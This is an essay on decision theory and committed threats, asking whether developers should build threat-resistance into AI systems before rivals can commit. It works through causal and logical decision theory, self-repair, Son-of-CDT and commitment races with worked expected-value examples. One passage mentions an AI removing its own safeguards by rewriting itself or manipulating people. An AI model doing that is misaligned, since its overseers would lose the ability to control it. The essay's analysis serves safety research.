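# Making AI systems resistant to committed threats before they meet rivals

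## Committed threats and the limits of self-repair

In game theory, a commitment is a choice of future behaviour that its maker will not or cannot revise. For example, a company can commit by signing a contract with a ruinous penalty clause, and a piece of software can commit by starting a process it cannot stop. A committed threat is a commitment to harm a target unless the target gives way, even though carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. If the threatener is still free to choose after the target refuses, it has no reason to carry out the threat, so a sensible target can ignore it. A committed threatener no longer has that freedom, so the target has to take the threat seriously.

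Such threats concern anyone who builds AI systems that will bargain or compete with others. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. A rival with a copy of an AI could work out in advance whether that AI would give in.

An AI that is capable enough to be worth threatening may also be capable enough to notice this weakness. It could then attempt self-repair by rewriting its own decision procedure or building a successor with a better one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) rejected the hope that developers could rely on self-repair against every committed threat. On their analysis, an AI that chooses by the causal effects of its acts will repair itself against predicaments that begin after the repair, but will stay vulnerable in those that began before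 it. Some people therefore argue for early installation, in which developers build in the resistance before rivals can commit against the AI. That may mean before deployment or even before training.

### The 100-unit threat case

Suppose an AI holds 100 units of something it values, and a threatener demands 40 of them. The threatener can bind itself to destroy all 100 if the AI refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off by 10.

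| What happens | AI gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 0 |
| Threat, and the AI concedes | 60 | 40 |
| Threat, the AI refuses, and the threatener carries it out | 0 | −10 |

If the threatener has not committed, the AI can safely refuse, because the threatener will walk away with 0 rather than lose 10 by doing the damage. If the threatener has committed, the AI gets 0 if it refuses and 60 if it concedes, so an AI that weighs only those two consequences hands over the 40 units.

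Whether committing is worthwhile depends on how likely the AI is to concede. Call that chance p. The threatener's expected gain is

40p − 10(1 − p) = 50p − 10,

which beats the 0 from doing nothing whenever p is above 20%. A threatener who regards the AI's response as a coin toss expects to gain 15, and one who is certain of concession expects 40. The threshold is this low because the damage is cheap to inflict compared with the prize. In general it equals the cost of execution divided by the sum of that cost and the demand, here 10 over 50. If execution cost the threatener 40, it would need to be more than 50% sure of concession; if execution cost 1, a chance of about 2.4% would do. Half-hearted resistance therefore achieves little. In the 100-unit case the AI has to convince the threatener that it will refuse at least four times in five.

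Soares and Fallenstein describe a threat with the same structure, which they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus goes off after a day unless the AI wires the researcher $100 million. Here the researcher has a lot to lose, and if they simply maximised expected money, they would need to be at least 60% sure of payment before deploying the virus. Because they can predict the AI's response perfectly, they deploy it only if the AI would pay.

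### Causal and logical reasoning

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Soares and Fallenstein set out the procedure on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the point on the graph that stands for its act, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to each available act in turn, and works out what changes downstream, while everything upstream stays as it was. When the demand arrives in the 100-unit case, the threatener's commitment lies upstream, so it stands whether the AI concedes or refuses. A CDT agent therefore compares 60 with 0 and concedes. A threatener able to run the same calculation puts p at 100% and commits. The AI ends with 60, but it would have ended with 100 if it had been the sort of AI that refuses.

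Philosophers have argued over this structure since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A predictor offers a player two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The prediction has already been made, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and, against a good predictor, usually leaves with $1,000.

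Defenders of CDT do not accept this as a refutation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which argues against CDT, quotes the philosopher James Joyce's argument that a player may well wish she had been the type who leaves the $1,000 behind, and still be right to take it, given the type she is. By the same reasoning, an AI under a committed threat could wish it were harder to exploit and still be right to give in. Opponents reply, according to *On Functional Decision Theory*, that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent.

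A causal reasoner does have one route to refusal. If the predictor works by simulating the player, the player cannot be sure of not being the simulation, whose choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that, at even odds of being the simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both. The idea helps less in the 100-unit case. Suppose the AI gives even odds to being a simulation inside the threatener's forecast, and expects its other instance to concede. Refusing gains 40 if it is the simulation, because then no threat follows, and loses 60 if it is real. That is an average loss of 10, so the AI concedes. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies open to such an agent include the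 best one it could have picked in advance, but this does not rule out worse ones.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The threatener's forecast is one such prediction. If the procedure outputs "concede", the threatener forecasts concession and commits, and the AI ends with 60. If it outputs "refuse", the threatener forecasts refusal and doesn't commit, and the AI keeps 100. An LDT agent would therefore refuse, even after receiving the demand.

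Yudkowsky and Soares work this through for their own theory in the family, functional decision theory (FDT), using a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. A program already running will publish material that costs both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim wires $1,000. A CDT agent pays, although beforehand it would have paid for a way to commit itself to refusing. Even an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer makes mistakes rarely enough. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average against $1,000 for paying, so the agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so it pays. (The paper prints the second percentage as 0.011%, apparently by mistake.)

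Developers can decide what to build without settling which theory is right about the moment of choice, because the two sides are much closer on the question of design. Soares and Fallenstein observe that causal reasoning favours paying once the virus is out, but also favours building agents that refuse, provided the builder decides before the blackmail begins. A convinced follower of CDT who designs an AI for a world with blackmailers should therefore want one that does not pay.

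Such a designer might install an updateless policy, a plan chosen for its expected value under an earlier standpoint (a prior) and followed even when later information shows that a step will bring a loss. Judged before any threat exists, the plan "concede if threatened" is worth 60 in the 100-unit case and "refuse if threatened" is worth 100. An AI with an updateless policy picks the second and keeps to it when the demand comes. But Soares and Fallenstein note that if the AI still evaluates its plans causally, it will keep conceding to threats that depend on something its choice of plan cannot causally affect.

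### What self-repair reaches

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will pay to restrict its own later choices if it has advance notice. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent might pay $100 before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives to have an assistant stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot unless the agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Given a surprise opportunity after the predictor has gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Self-repair can replace the armed assistant, and the repaired agent does not want to undo the change. Which cases self-repair covers depends on the order of events.

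Suppose a threatener commits to its threat at time 0, the AI repairs itself at time 1, and the demand arrives at time 2. At time 1, the AI reviews its decision procedure and must decide which threats the new version will refuse.

The case is different for a rival who decides whether to commit at some point after time 1, because that rival sees the AI as it is after the rewrite. The rival commits if the new version concedes, but stays away if it refuses, expecting to lose 10 by committing. The rewrite is therefore one of the causes of the rival's decision, and the causal reasoner credits the rewrite with the full difference between 100 and 60.

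The calculation is different for the threat from time 0, because the commitment already exists and no rewrite at time 1 can prevent it. A version of the AI that refuses at time 2 gets 0 and a version that concedes gets 60, so extending the refusal to this threat loses 60 and gains nothing. The AI still has no reason to extend the refusal if it is unsure whether anyone has committed. If it puts the chance at q, extending the refusal loses 60q on average, and it makes no difference in the cases where nobody has committed. The AI therefore has a reason to make an exception for old commitments whenever q is above zero.

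The repaired AI refuses new threats but gives in to old ones. Decision theorists call the result Son-of-CDT, the decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose to adopt. Arbital's example is an agent that becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am and meets Newcomb's predictor at 9am. The agent wants its later self to take one box if the predictor scanned its brain at 8am, but both boxes if the scan was at 6am. The predictor foresees the rewrite and is equally accurate in both cases. People disagree about whether Son-of-CDT would remain exploitable in practice, but the exception for old threats follows directly from how a CDT agent evaluates the rewrite.

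One could object that the threatener at time 0 presumably foresaw the repair, so if the AI had been going to make itself refuse every threat, the threatener would have foreseen that too and never committed. This is correct, and an LDT agent would act on it at time 1. A CDT agent can agree and still not act on it, because the forecast was made before the rewrite and CDT holds fixed whatever its choice cannot causally affect. The threatener therefore foresees a rewrite that makes an exception for threats like its own.

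Soares and Fallenstein constructed a variant of their virus story, Retro Blackmail, to show this. The researcher obtains the AI's original source code, the AI then has a chance to rewrite itself, and only after that the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. An AI disposed to patch itself against paying would be safe, since the researcher could deduce the patch from the old code. A CDT agent declines the patch and, on one way of drawing the causal graph, would pay up to $49 million to avoid having it.

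In that story, the code is stolen before the repair and the decision to threaten comes after it, so the date of the commitment cannot be all that matters. The repair must also be able to influence the forecast the threatener relies on. Cooper and colleagues mention the extreme case of a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. A causal reasoner would consider any later moment too late to influence that prediction.

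The same pattern appears in cases without threats. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an AI about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and either can gain by defecting alone. Before the copying, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged and defects, even though its preferences and the game are the same.

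Suppose that before time 0 the AI in the 100-unit case already had a commitment-resistant disposition, meaning a settled tendency not to give threateners what they want. The threatener examines the AI, estimates a less than 20% chance that it will concede, and expects to lose by committing. It therefore makes no demand at time 2, and the AI keeps its 100 units. If it did face a demand, this AI would behave exactly like one that had adopted blanket refusal at time 1, but its refusal was in place early enough to affect the threatener's decision.

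This works only if the threatener can detect the disposition and cares about losing 10. The disposition also has to survive self-repair. If the AI would drop it at time 1 for fear that somebody had already committed, a competent forecaster at time 0 will foresee that and commit anyway. Some threateners may also commit whatever disposition they find, through error or stubbornness, in which case the refusing AI gets 0 and a conceding one would have kept 60. Let e be the chance of that, and assume that the threatener always commits against an AI that concedes. The refusing AI expects 100(1 − e), which is better than 60 as long as e is below 40%. That is likely only if rivals check the AI's disposition before they commit.

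Developers can act before time 0, and if they don't, an AI that reasons causally will see no benefit at time 1 in fixing the omission. They have to decide whether to install a commitment-resistant disposition that early or rely on self-repair and accept the gap it leaves. One worry about acting early is that nobody can yet say precisely what to install. Soares and Fallenstein concede that there is no satisfactory formal account of what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output. Arbital leaves the definition of blackmail open, partly because a threatener might alter its own preferences until it enjoyed doing the harm and could deny that it was threatening anyone. A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a set of experiments with agents built on language models, relies on examples instead of a precise definition. It tells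 the agent to ignore a protester who threatens to stop watering his houseplants, but to give in when a threat is severe and credible enough. Commitment is a way of making threats credible, so that rule would favour the threateners who commit themselves, whom the disposition is supposed to resist. The other worry is that a disposition fixed before the AI has met anyone may lead it to refuse demands it ought to accept, and so to fight when it could have settled. Arbital describes two players dividing $10, one bound to offer $1 and the other bound to reject anything under $9, so both get nothing. If each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, which theorists call a commitment race, early installation could make such outcomes more common.

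## The argument for early installation, premise by premise

The argument for early installation has four premises:

1. The AI will meet counterparts that can predict its behaviour and commit themselves to threats.
2. If the AI starts from causal decision theory (CDT), self-repair will leave it exposed to commitments that rivals made earlier.
3. Reflection will not lead the AI to a better decision theory unaided.
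4. A commitment-resistant disposition that developers install would deter threats that self-repair cannot.

Proponents conclude that developers should install such a disposition before rivals can commit to threats. This conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that developers can build the disposition and that its drawbacks would do less harm than the threats it prevents.

A 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, and Michael Cohen touched on nearly every step. Cohen shared most of the views of Yudkowsky's institute but doubted that decision theory mattered much. He thought a superintelligent AI that had the right goals and used causal decision theory (CDT) would have a more than 99% chance of securing humanity's future. He knew that it would soon rewrite itself, and he trusted whatever it chose to become. Yudkowsky answered that CDT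 might be good enough for a first AI with a narrow task and no freedom to modify itself, but that a more ambitious one would lose nearly everything to rivals with a better decision theory.

### Rivals that predict and commit

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect interactions between AI systems to become more common, and the stakes to rise, as AI controls more of the world. They also note that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists usually study. The ability to commit may be one of these differences. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on preventing conflict between AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. If a subagent is instructed to do damage unless the target pays, the target can read the instructions and see that pleading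 is useless.

The argument for early installation depends on rivals predicting well, because an AI that refuses to concede benefits only if its rivals can tell that it will refuse. An AI that concedes suffers even if they predict badly, since a rival who is only guessing will still commit in the 100-unit threat case. Similarly, drivers who know that a self-driving car always brakes can cut in front of it, but a car that holds its course deters them only if they know that it will.

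Cohen doubted that there would be any rivals. He argued that a first AI with no limits on its abilities would secure a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building something able to challenge it. He thought this argument was sufficient by itself, though he admitted that relying on it alone would be a considerable retreat. He then extended it to AIs with limited abilities, arguing that such an AI would count as a success only if it could prevent challengers, and that developers who had built one would gain nothing more from a better decision theory.

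Cohen's objection is good for an AI that has already won, but weaker for the period before that, when the AI can still lose a great deal to threats. The threatener in Retro Blackmail is a human researcher who has obtained the AI's source code, and someone like that could act on the AI's first day. A second developer might have a system of similar ability only a few months behind, so the first AI would have to secure its advantage while a rival could already make commitments. Some decision theorists also worry about threats from AIs elsewhere in the universe, which a head start on Earth would not prevent, but these are much more speculative. The longer the first AI's lead, the less likely dangerous encounters are, but a lead doesn't rule them out.

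### What a causal reasoner passes on to its successor

The premise about self-repair applies only to an AI that starts from CDT, and few people would build one on purpose. Even philosophers who defend CDT as a standard of rational choice can advise developers to build an AI that chooses differently. Moreover, language models acquire their attitudes during training rather than from a decision rule that developers write into them.

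Training can push a model towards causal decision theory (CDT) without anyone planning it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 favoured CDT more after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The experimenters think such attitudes in more powerful models may be extremely important, and they want measurements in more realistic settings.

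The arithmetic of the game suggests one way this can happen. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If the copy cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 2c on average and defecting earns

3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c.

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the value of c. A training process that compares the two acts while holding the copy's behaviour fixed will therefore reinforce defection, even though two cooperators would each earn twice as much as two defectors. Developers who never considered decision theory could produce a causal reasoner this way.

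Such an AI would rewrite itself into Son-of-CDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the new agent makes every later choice using the causal picture the old version had at the moment of the rewrite, so it does well in dilemmas that begin afterwards.

Yudkowsky's claim in the 2018 exchange was more pessimistic. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He argued that a responder who follows logical decision theory (LDT) could predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT proposer would foresee the refusal, offer $9.99 and keep $0.01, because a cent is better than nothing. The responder could limit any successor that the CDT agent built to the same cent.

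Cohen asked why the AI could not anticipate this. If it can modify itself freely and no other advanced AI exists yet, it could work through Yudkowsky's reasoning and make itself unexploitable before a dangerous adversary arrives. On Soares and Fallenstein's account, this should work because the encounter begins after the AI has modified itself. If the modified AI will offer $5 and no more, a responder who inspects it before choosing a policy can get only $5 or nothing.

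Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt. Before building its successor, the AI forecasts that the future rival will refuse anything under $9.99, whatever successor it meets, and treats this forecast as a fact it cannot influence. A successor that offers $5 will then earn nothing and one that offers $9.99 will earn a cent, so the AI builds the second. Refusing is profitable for the rival because the AI reasons this way and the rival can simulate that reasoning. The AI cannot use this connection between its reasoning and the rival's refusal, because a causal reasoner recognises control only through physical consequences. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents, and the agents they build, lose all the "precommitment wars".

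Cohen and Yudkowsky were assuming different kinds of rival. Cohen's rival responds to the successor's code, so rewriting that code helps cause the rival's policy, and self-repair works. Yudkowsky's rival responds to the reasoning that produced the code. It could treat two identical programs differently because a causal reasoner wrote one of them, and then no change to the code would help. DiGiovanni also suggests that advanced AIs might make their commitments depend on the beliefs or decision theory behind another party's commitment, but calls this idea more speculative.

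Ignoring the successor's firmness would also be a gamble for the rival. It earns $9.99 if the successor gives way and nothing otherwise, while settling earns a sure $5, so the rival has to be slightly more than 50% confident that the successor will give way. Yudkowsky may be right about some rivals, but the case for early installation depends only on the weaker result that self-repair fails against commitments it comes too late to influence.

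A rival that cares about a successor's origins can act on them only if it knows them, as Linda Linsefors pointed out in the same discussion. The successor could hide its history by passing itself off as an agent that had always reasoned logically, or by leaving the rival unsure. On the figures above, concealment works if it brings the rival's confidence below about 50%. It would not work against the researcher in Retro Blackmail, who obtained the source code before the rewrite. It would also be difficult if the developers had published how they trained the AI, or if the rival had reason to think that most AIs began as causal reasoners.

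Cohen also objected that nobody could say what Son-of-CDT was. He asked, for example, how far down a line of descendants the label would apply. Yudkowsky considered it a particular algorithm on which CDT agents tend to converge, as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen replied that it could be literally anything, because what a CDT agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. The agent would consider every successor it could create before the LDT rival existed, and if the rival would treat one of them fairly, the agent would build that one.

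Yudkowsky seems partly right, because Soares and Fallenstein's description fixes the rule by which a CDT agent picks its successor. But the successor that rule produces depends on what the AI expects of its rivals. The AI will build a successor that refuses threats if it expects rivals to read its code, but one that gives in if it expects them to look behind the code to what produced it. Developers who rely on self-repair are therefore also relying on what the AI will believe about rivals that nobody has met.

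Perhaps the CDT agent could avoid all this by handing over to a full LDT agent, which reasons logically about all predictions, including old ones. Suppose the CDT agent wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, hand over to a hybrid like Son-of-CDT, or hand over to the full LDT agent. If all three want paperclips and the full LDT agent gathers the most resources, the CDT agent should apparently choose that one.

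The objection runs into the same problem that keeps self-repair from working against old threats. If Newcomb's predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the handover, the CDT agent takes the contents as given. It then expects the hybrid to get $1,000 more than the full LDT agent would, so it prefers the hybrid. The full LDT agent would do better only if the handover caused the predictor to look again and revise the prediction. One defender of the objection, when challenged, conceded having assumed this. Building a separate successor poses the same choice as rewriting oneself, because CDT gives no special weight to whether a change happens inside or outside the agent.

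### Whether reflection leads to a better theory

An AI that reflects on CDT will not be content with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they object that CDT gives its followers reason to change their method as soon as possible. Soares and Fallenstein observe that this would hardly matter if the change led to a satisfactory theory. The change may not do so, because a CDT agent judges causally what counts as getting more of what it wants. This weakens the optimists' argument that an AI will have a motive to adopt a better theory once it sees that it could get more that way.

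In a discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a commenter called interstice took the optimistic view, suggesting that if CDT agents commit themselves to acting like LDT agents, this is an objective pressure towards such theories. DiGiovanni answered that the pressure exists only where a commitment causally influences what others predict, and that acting like an LDT agent in those situations does not imply acting like one elsewhere. DiGiovanni did allow that LDT might be the simplest generalisation of the behaviour. A system that learned to keep commitments in many ordinary cases might therefore accidentally extend the habit to cases where a CDT agent would see no reason for it, though developers could hardly count on this.

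Another online debate was about whether decision theories are more like factual beliefs or more like values. Intelligent agents with plenty of evidence tend to agree about facts, but two equally intelligent agents can indefinitely want different things. One participant thought that decision theories resemble values, because CDT agents and followers of evidential decision theory (EDT, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out) rewrite themselves into different things. An opponent found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma.

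The first participant agreed that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with copies, but maintained that they would behave differently from rewritten EDT agents. According to another comment, the difference is that a rewritten CDT agent cooperates only with copies whose behaviour its commitment can causally affect, so it would not cooperate with a copy too far away for any signal to reach.

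The opponent then settled for the weaker claim that decision theories converge in the way probability judgements do. Even ideal reasoners do not all reach the same beliefs, because a reasoner who gives a possibility zero probability will never come to believe in it, whatever the evidence. They converge only within classes that share certain starting points. The opponent guessed that all actual minds belong to a single class of decision theories, but called the matter unstudied and claimed no confidence about it. The opponent also thought the contrast with values was too sharp, because an agent has to reason a great deal to find out what its values amount to.

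This concession gives the advocates of early installation most of what they need. If causal reasoners form a class of their own, an AI in that class won't leave it by becoming more intelligent. One reason to expect this is that CDT does not produce the surprises that lead people to correct false beliefs. An AI with a wrong map of a city will eventually find that a street on the map doesn't exist, but an AI that takes both of Newcomb's boxes expects to leave with $1,000 and does. It may wish the predictor had filled the other box, but nothing that happened contradicts what it believed.

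DiGiovanni states in passing, citing Cooper and colleagues, that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. If so, the bargaining incentives of future AIs might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody locks those attitudes in. The agenda treats the extent of this dependence as an open question. If the dependence is strong, an attitude a model acquired by accident in training could outlast the model.

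Researchers who test language models already assess skill and attitude separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions created by a team at Redwood Research. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 probe attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A model could correctly work out what each decision theory recommends and still follow either one. This division doesn't show that decision theories resemble values. To establish that, one would want to know whether models' attitudes move in a common direction as they score higher on the questions with correct answers.

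A more serious doubt about the premise is that the argument from causal self-assessment assumes an AI reviews its decision theory only by applying it. A philosopher who accepts CDT can be persuaded by an argument to abandon it without first calculating the causal benefits of changing her mind. An AI that learned to reason from human writing might do the same. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, would rather have an AI solve decision theory by doing good philosophy, though he regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. So the premise is convincing for an agent that applies CDT even to the choice of its own principles. For an AI that reasons less strictly, it supports only the weaker conclusion that developers cannot count on reflection to fix the problem, or to fix it before a rival commits.

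### Whether an installed disposition would deter

A disposition cannot deter a rival who expects the AI to remove it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist over time, a persistence he calls "tiling". He stresses that developers must ensure that an AI has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. His basic results concern agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. A refusal rule added to an AI that otherwise reasons causally looks much less secure, because that AI would want to exempt threats that might already exist. The developers would also have to change how the AI judges modifications to itself.

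Yudkowsky's answer to Cohen also creates a problem for early installation. If a rival can ignore a CDT agent's attempt to become unexploitable, perhaps it can also ignore developers' attempt to make their AI unexploitable. DiGiovanni counts changes to an AI's values or decision theory as commitments, so in that sense early installation is another commitment that a rival can respond to or disregard.

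A defender of early installation can reply that Yudkowsky's rival was stubborn because it expected the CDT agent to foresee the stubbornness and accommodate it. If the developers would install the disposition even after forecasting a stubborn rival, stubbornness gains the rival nothing. But this protects only developers who do not calculate as the AI does. In the 100-unit case, developers who do will leave the disposition out if they see a more than 40% chance that the rival will commit regardless. A rival able to predict the developers would then gain by committing regardless, and the developers would have repeated the AI's mistake of accommodating foreseen stubbornness, one step earlier.

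Other rivals might commit against a refusing AI without any such strategy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that conflict can leave everyone worse off and still look worthwhile beforehand to agents with extreme preferences or extreme prior beliefs. Suppose a threatener in the 100-unit case values the 40 units at 190 but still loses only 10 if its threat fails. It will commit if it thinks the AI is more than 5% likely to concede, since 10 / (190 + 10) is 5%. An AI that refused nine times in ten would deter an ordinary threatener but not this one. The same paper finds no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to converge on bargaining procedures similar enough to coordinate on fair demands.

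A rival may also prefer not to learn much about the AI it threatens. DiGiovanni mentions the worry that agents could base their demands on coarse facts about a counterpart, for fear that using detailed information would leave them open to exploitation. Such a threatener might threaten every AI of a general kind without checking which ones refuse. In the 100-unit case, that policy benefits the threatener as long as more than 20% of its targets concede. One developer's careful work would then do little to deter threats against its own AI, because deterrence would depend on how many other developers had done the same.

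These doubts affect how much early installation is worth. Let r be the chance that the AI meets a rival who commits too early for self-repair to help, and let d be the chance that an installed disposition deters such a rival. Without the disposition, the AI comes out of the encounter with 60. With it, the AI gets 100d on average. Early installation is therefore worth

r(100d − 60).

If r is 10% and d is 90%, the expected benefit is 3 units. If Cohen is nearly right about the first AI's advantage and r is only 1%, it is 0.3. If d is below 60%, the disposition makes the AI worse off, and a larger r increases the loss. Even in the favourable cases, the expected benefit is small compared with the 100 units at stake, so a disposition that also led the AI to refuse a few reasonable demands could easily lose more than it saved.

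## Which moment counts as early enough

Developers could give a system the disposition to resist committed threats at several points. If the deadline is deployment, they can finish the system, test it and add the disposition last. If the deadline is the end of training, the system has to learn the disposition during training. If the deadline is the start of training, they have to decide on the disposition while the system is only a design and a plan for gathering data.

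Each deadline protects against a different way of learning about an AI. Outsiders usually first meet an AI when its developers deploy it, but a thief could copy it during training, and a careful reader of the developers' plans might predict a good deal about it before training starts. This suggests that developers should act before a rival can predict how the system will behave. That deadline could fall before training, or years after deployment if the only dangerous rival does not exist yet.

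### What each party has learned

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a reason to prefer the last deadline. He describes agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in themselves when a threat is credible. Among such agents, the one that commits first can largely control the one that commits later. Kokotajlo adds that "first" and "later" refer to each agent's own timeline of learning about the others, not to clock time. At any point on that timeline, an agent submits to the commitments it has learned about so far.

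In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver sees her do it. If he doesn't see it and throws out his own wheel a few seconds later, they crash even though she acted first. In Kokotajlo's sense they committed at the same time, because neither knew what the other had done.

The outcome of the 100-unit threat case also depends on who learns what first. If the threatener learns that the AI will refuse before it has committed itself, it doesn't make the threat. If an AI that reasons causally learns of the threatener's commitment before settling its own policy, it concedes. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, both get their worst result. A disposition that developers installed in 2026 and kept secret therefore does not deter a rival who commits in 2030 without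 knowing about it.

A rival that has never observed the AI might still learn what it will do by reasoning about how such systems behave. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit is especially strong when agents can follow one another's reasoning from afar, because they can't bluff and someone else may commit while they keep thinking.

### Four rivals

Suppose the developers know what to install, and their AI would reason causally without it. Four rivals might threaten the AI. Three predict its behavior perfectly, each from a different source of information, and the fourth uses no information about it.

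A rival who waits to inspect the finished system is the easiest to deter, because the developers can install the disposition to resist threats as late as the day before release. If the system instead fixed its vulnerability to threats itself, that would also be in time.

Inspection may be hard, however. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents whose commitments depend on each other's have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Rivals may have only partial knowledge, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) offers a first model of that case, in which programs act on beliefs about each other's code. In its experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, but in the form of collusion. Developers who make an AI's refusals easy to read might therefore also make it easier for the AI to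 fix prices with others. These were toy programs, though, and the paper acknowledges a large gap between them and language models.

A rival who copied the AI midway through training can test the threat on its copy. If the AI already had the disposition to refuse when it was copied, the copy refuses and the rival stays away. If the developers added the disposition afterwards, the copy concedes and the rival commits. The finished AI then refuses and ends with 0, when it would have kept 60 without the disposition. A more careful rival would consider that later training might have changed the AI, but it would still commit unless it was at least 80% sure that the finished AI refuses. Developers who discover the theft before the rival commits therefore have a reason to publicise the change and let others check it.

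The AI usually cannot tell whether such a copy exists. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) compares simulating another player to paying for that player to make a commitment, where the player doesn't know whether anyone will observe the commitment and the observer controls how likely that is. An AI in this position needs a single policy that serves it reasonably well whether or not a rival has simulated it.

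The next rival predicts the AI from its developers' published plans, so the plans have to mention the disposition and the rival has to believe them. Installing the disposition before training begins isn't enough. Once the plans have deterred this rival, developers who reason causally have an incentive to break their word, because keeping it gains them nothing more from this rival and a refusing AI would still lose 60 against anyone who commits regardless. A rival who expects this will discount the plans, unless the developers let outsiders verify the training or would suffer for breaking a promise.

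The last rival commits blindly against whatever AI appears. No installation date deters it, because nothing about the AI enters into its decision. Such a rival need not be irrational. Looking first saves it 10 units whenever the AI would have refused, so if AIs concede with probability p, and p is above 20%, a perfect look is worth

10(1 − p).

Rivals have less reason to check whether an AI will refuse to concede as refusal becomes rarer. Inspecting an AI is worth 5 units to a rival if half of AIs concede, but only 0.5 if 95% do. In the second case, a rival that would lose 1 unit by inspecting commits to its threat without doing so.

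The table gives the AI's result in each case, assuming that an AI that repairs itself can tell which rival it faces and that an AI with the installed disposition refuses all four.

| What the developers do | Rival inspects the finished AI | Rival copied it midway | Rival reads the plans | Rival commits blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install nothing, and the AI stays as it is | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
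| Install nothing, but the AI repairs itself before release | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Install refusal after the copying, unannounced | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install refusal before the copying, unannounced | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Install refusal from the start and publish the plan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Missing a deadline is worse than doing nothing, because an AI that refuses a rival it has failed to deter loses the 60 units it could have kept. If the four rivals are equally likely, self-repair averages 70 units. Unannounced installation averages 50 if it happens before the copying and 25 if it happens after. Only installation from the start with a published plan does better than self-repair, averaging 75.

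Most rivals may be inspectors. If 70% are, and the other three kinds make up 10% each, self-repair averages 88 and the published plan 90. The margin is small in both cases because early installation scores 60 lower than self-repair against each blind rival, which offsets much of the 40 it gains against each rival that it alone deters. Developers who suspect that they are too late for most of the rivals that matter would do better to leave the AI to repair itself.

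### The developers' own moment of choice

Developers also choose at a particular moment. If they reason causally, they treat every commitment and forecast that rivals have made by then as fixed. Suppose a rival has already studied the developers, predicted what they will build and committed to a threat. Causal developers would write in an exception for this rival, and for any other threat made before their own decision, just as the AI would when repairing itself. Handing the decision to the company's founders, or to whoever taught them, has the same problem, because those people also chose at some moment, after some forecasts had been made.

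The regress matters less with each step back, because fewer rivals remain beyond the developer's influence. A rival that forecasts an AI before its developers have decided how to build it has to predict the developers' decisions, which is much harder than running a stolen copy of the AI. A developer who acts before training starts can still influence rivals that copy the AI or read the plans for it, even if some more remote threatener is out of reach.

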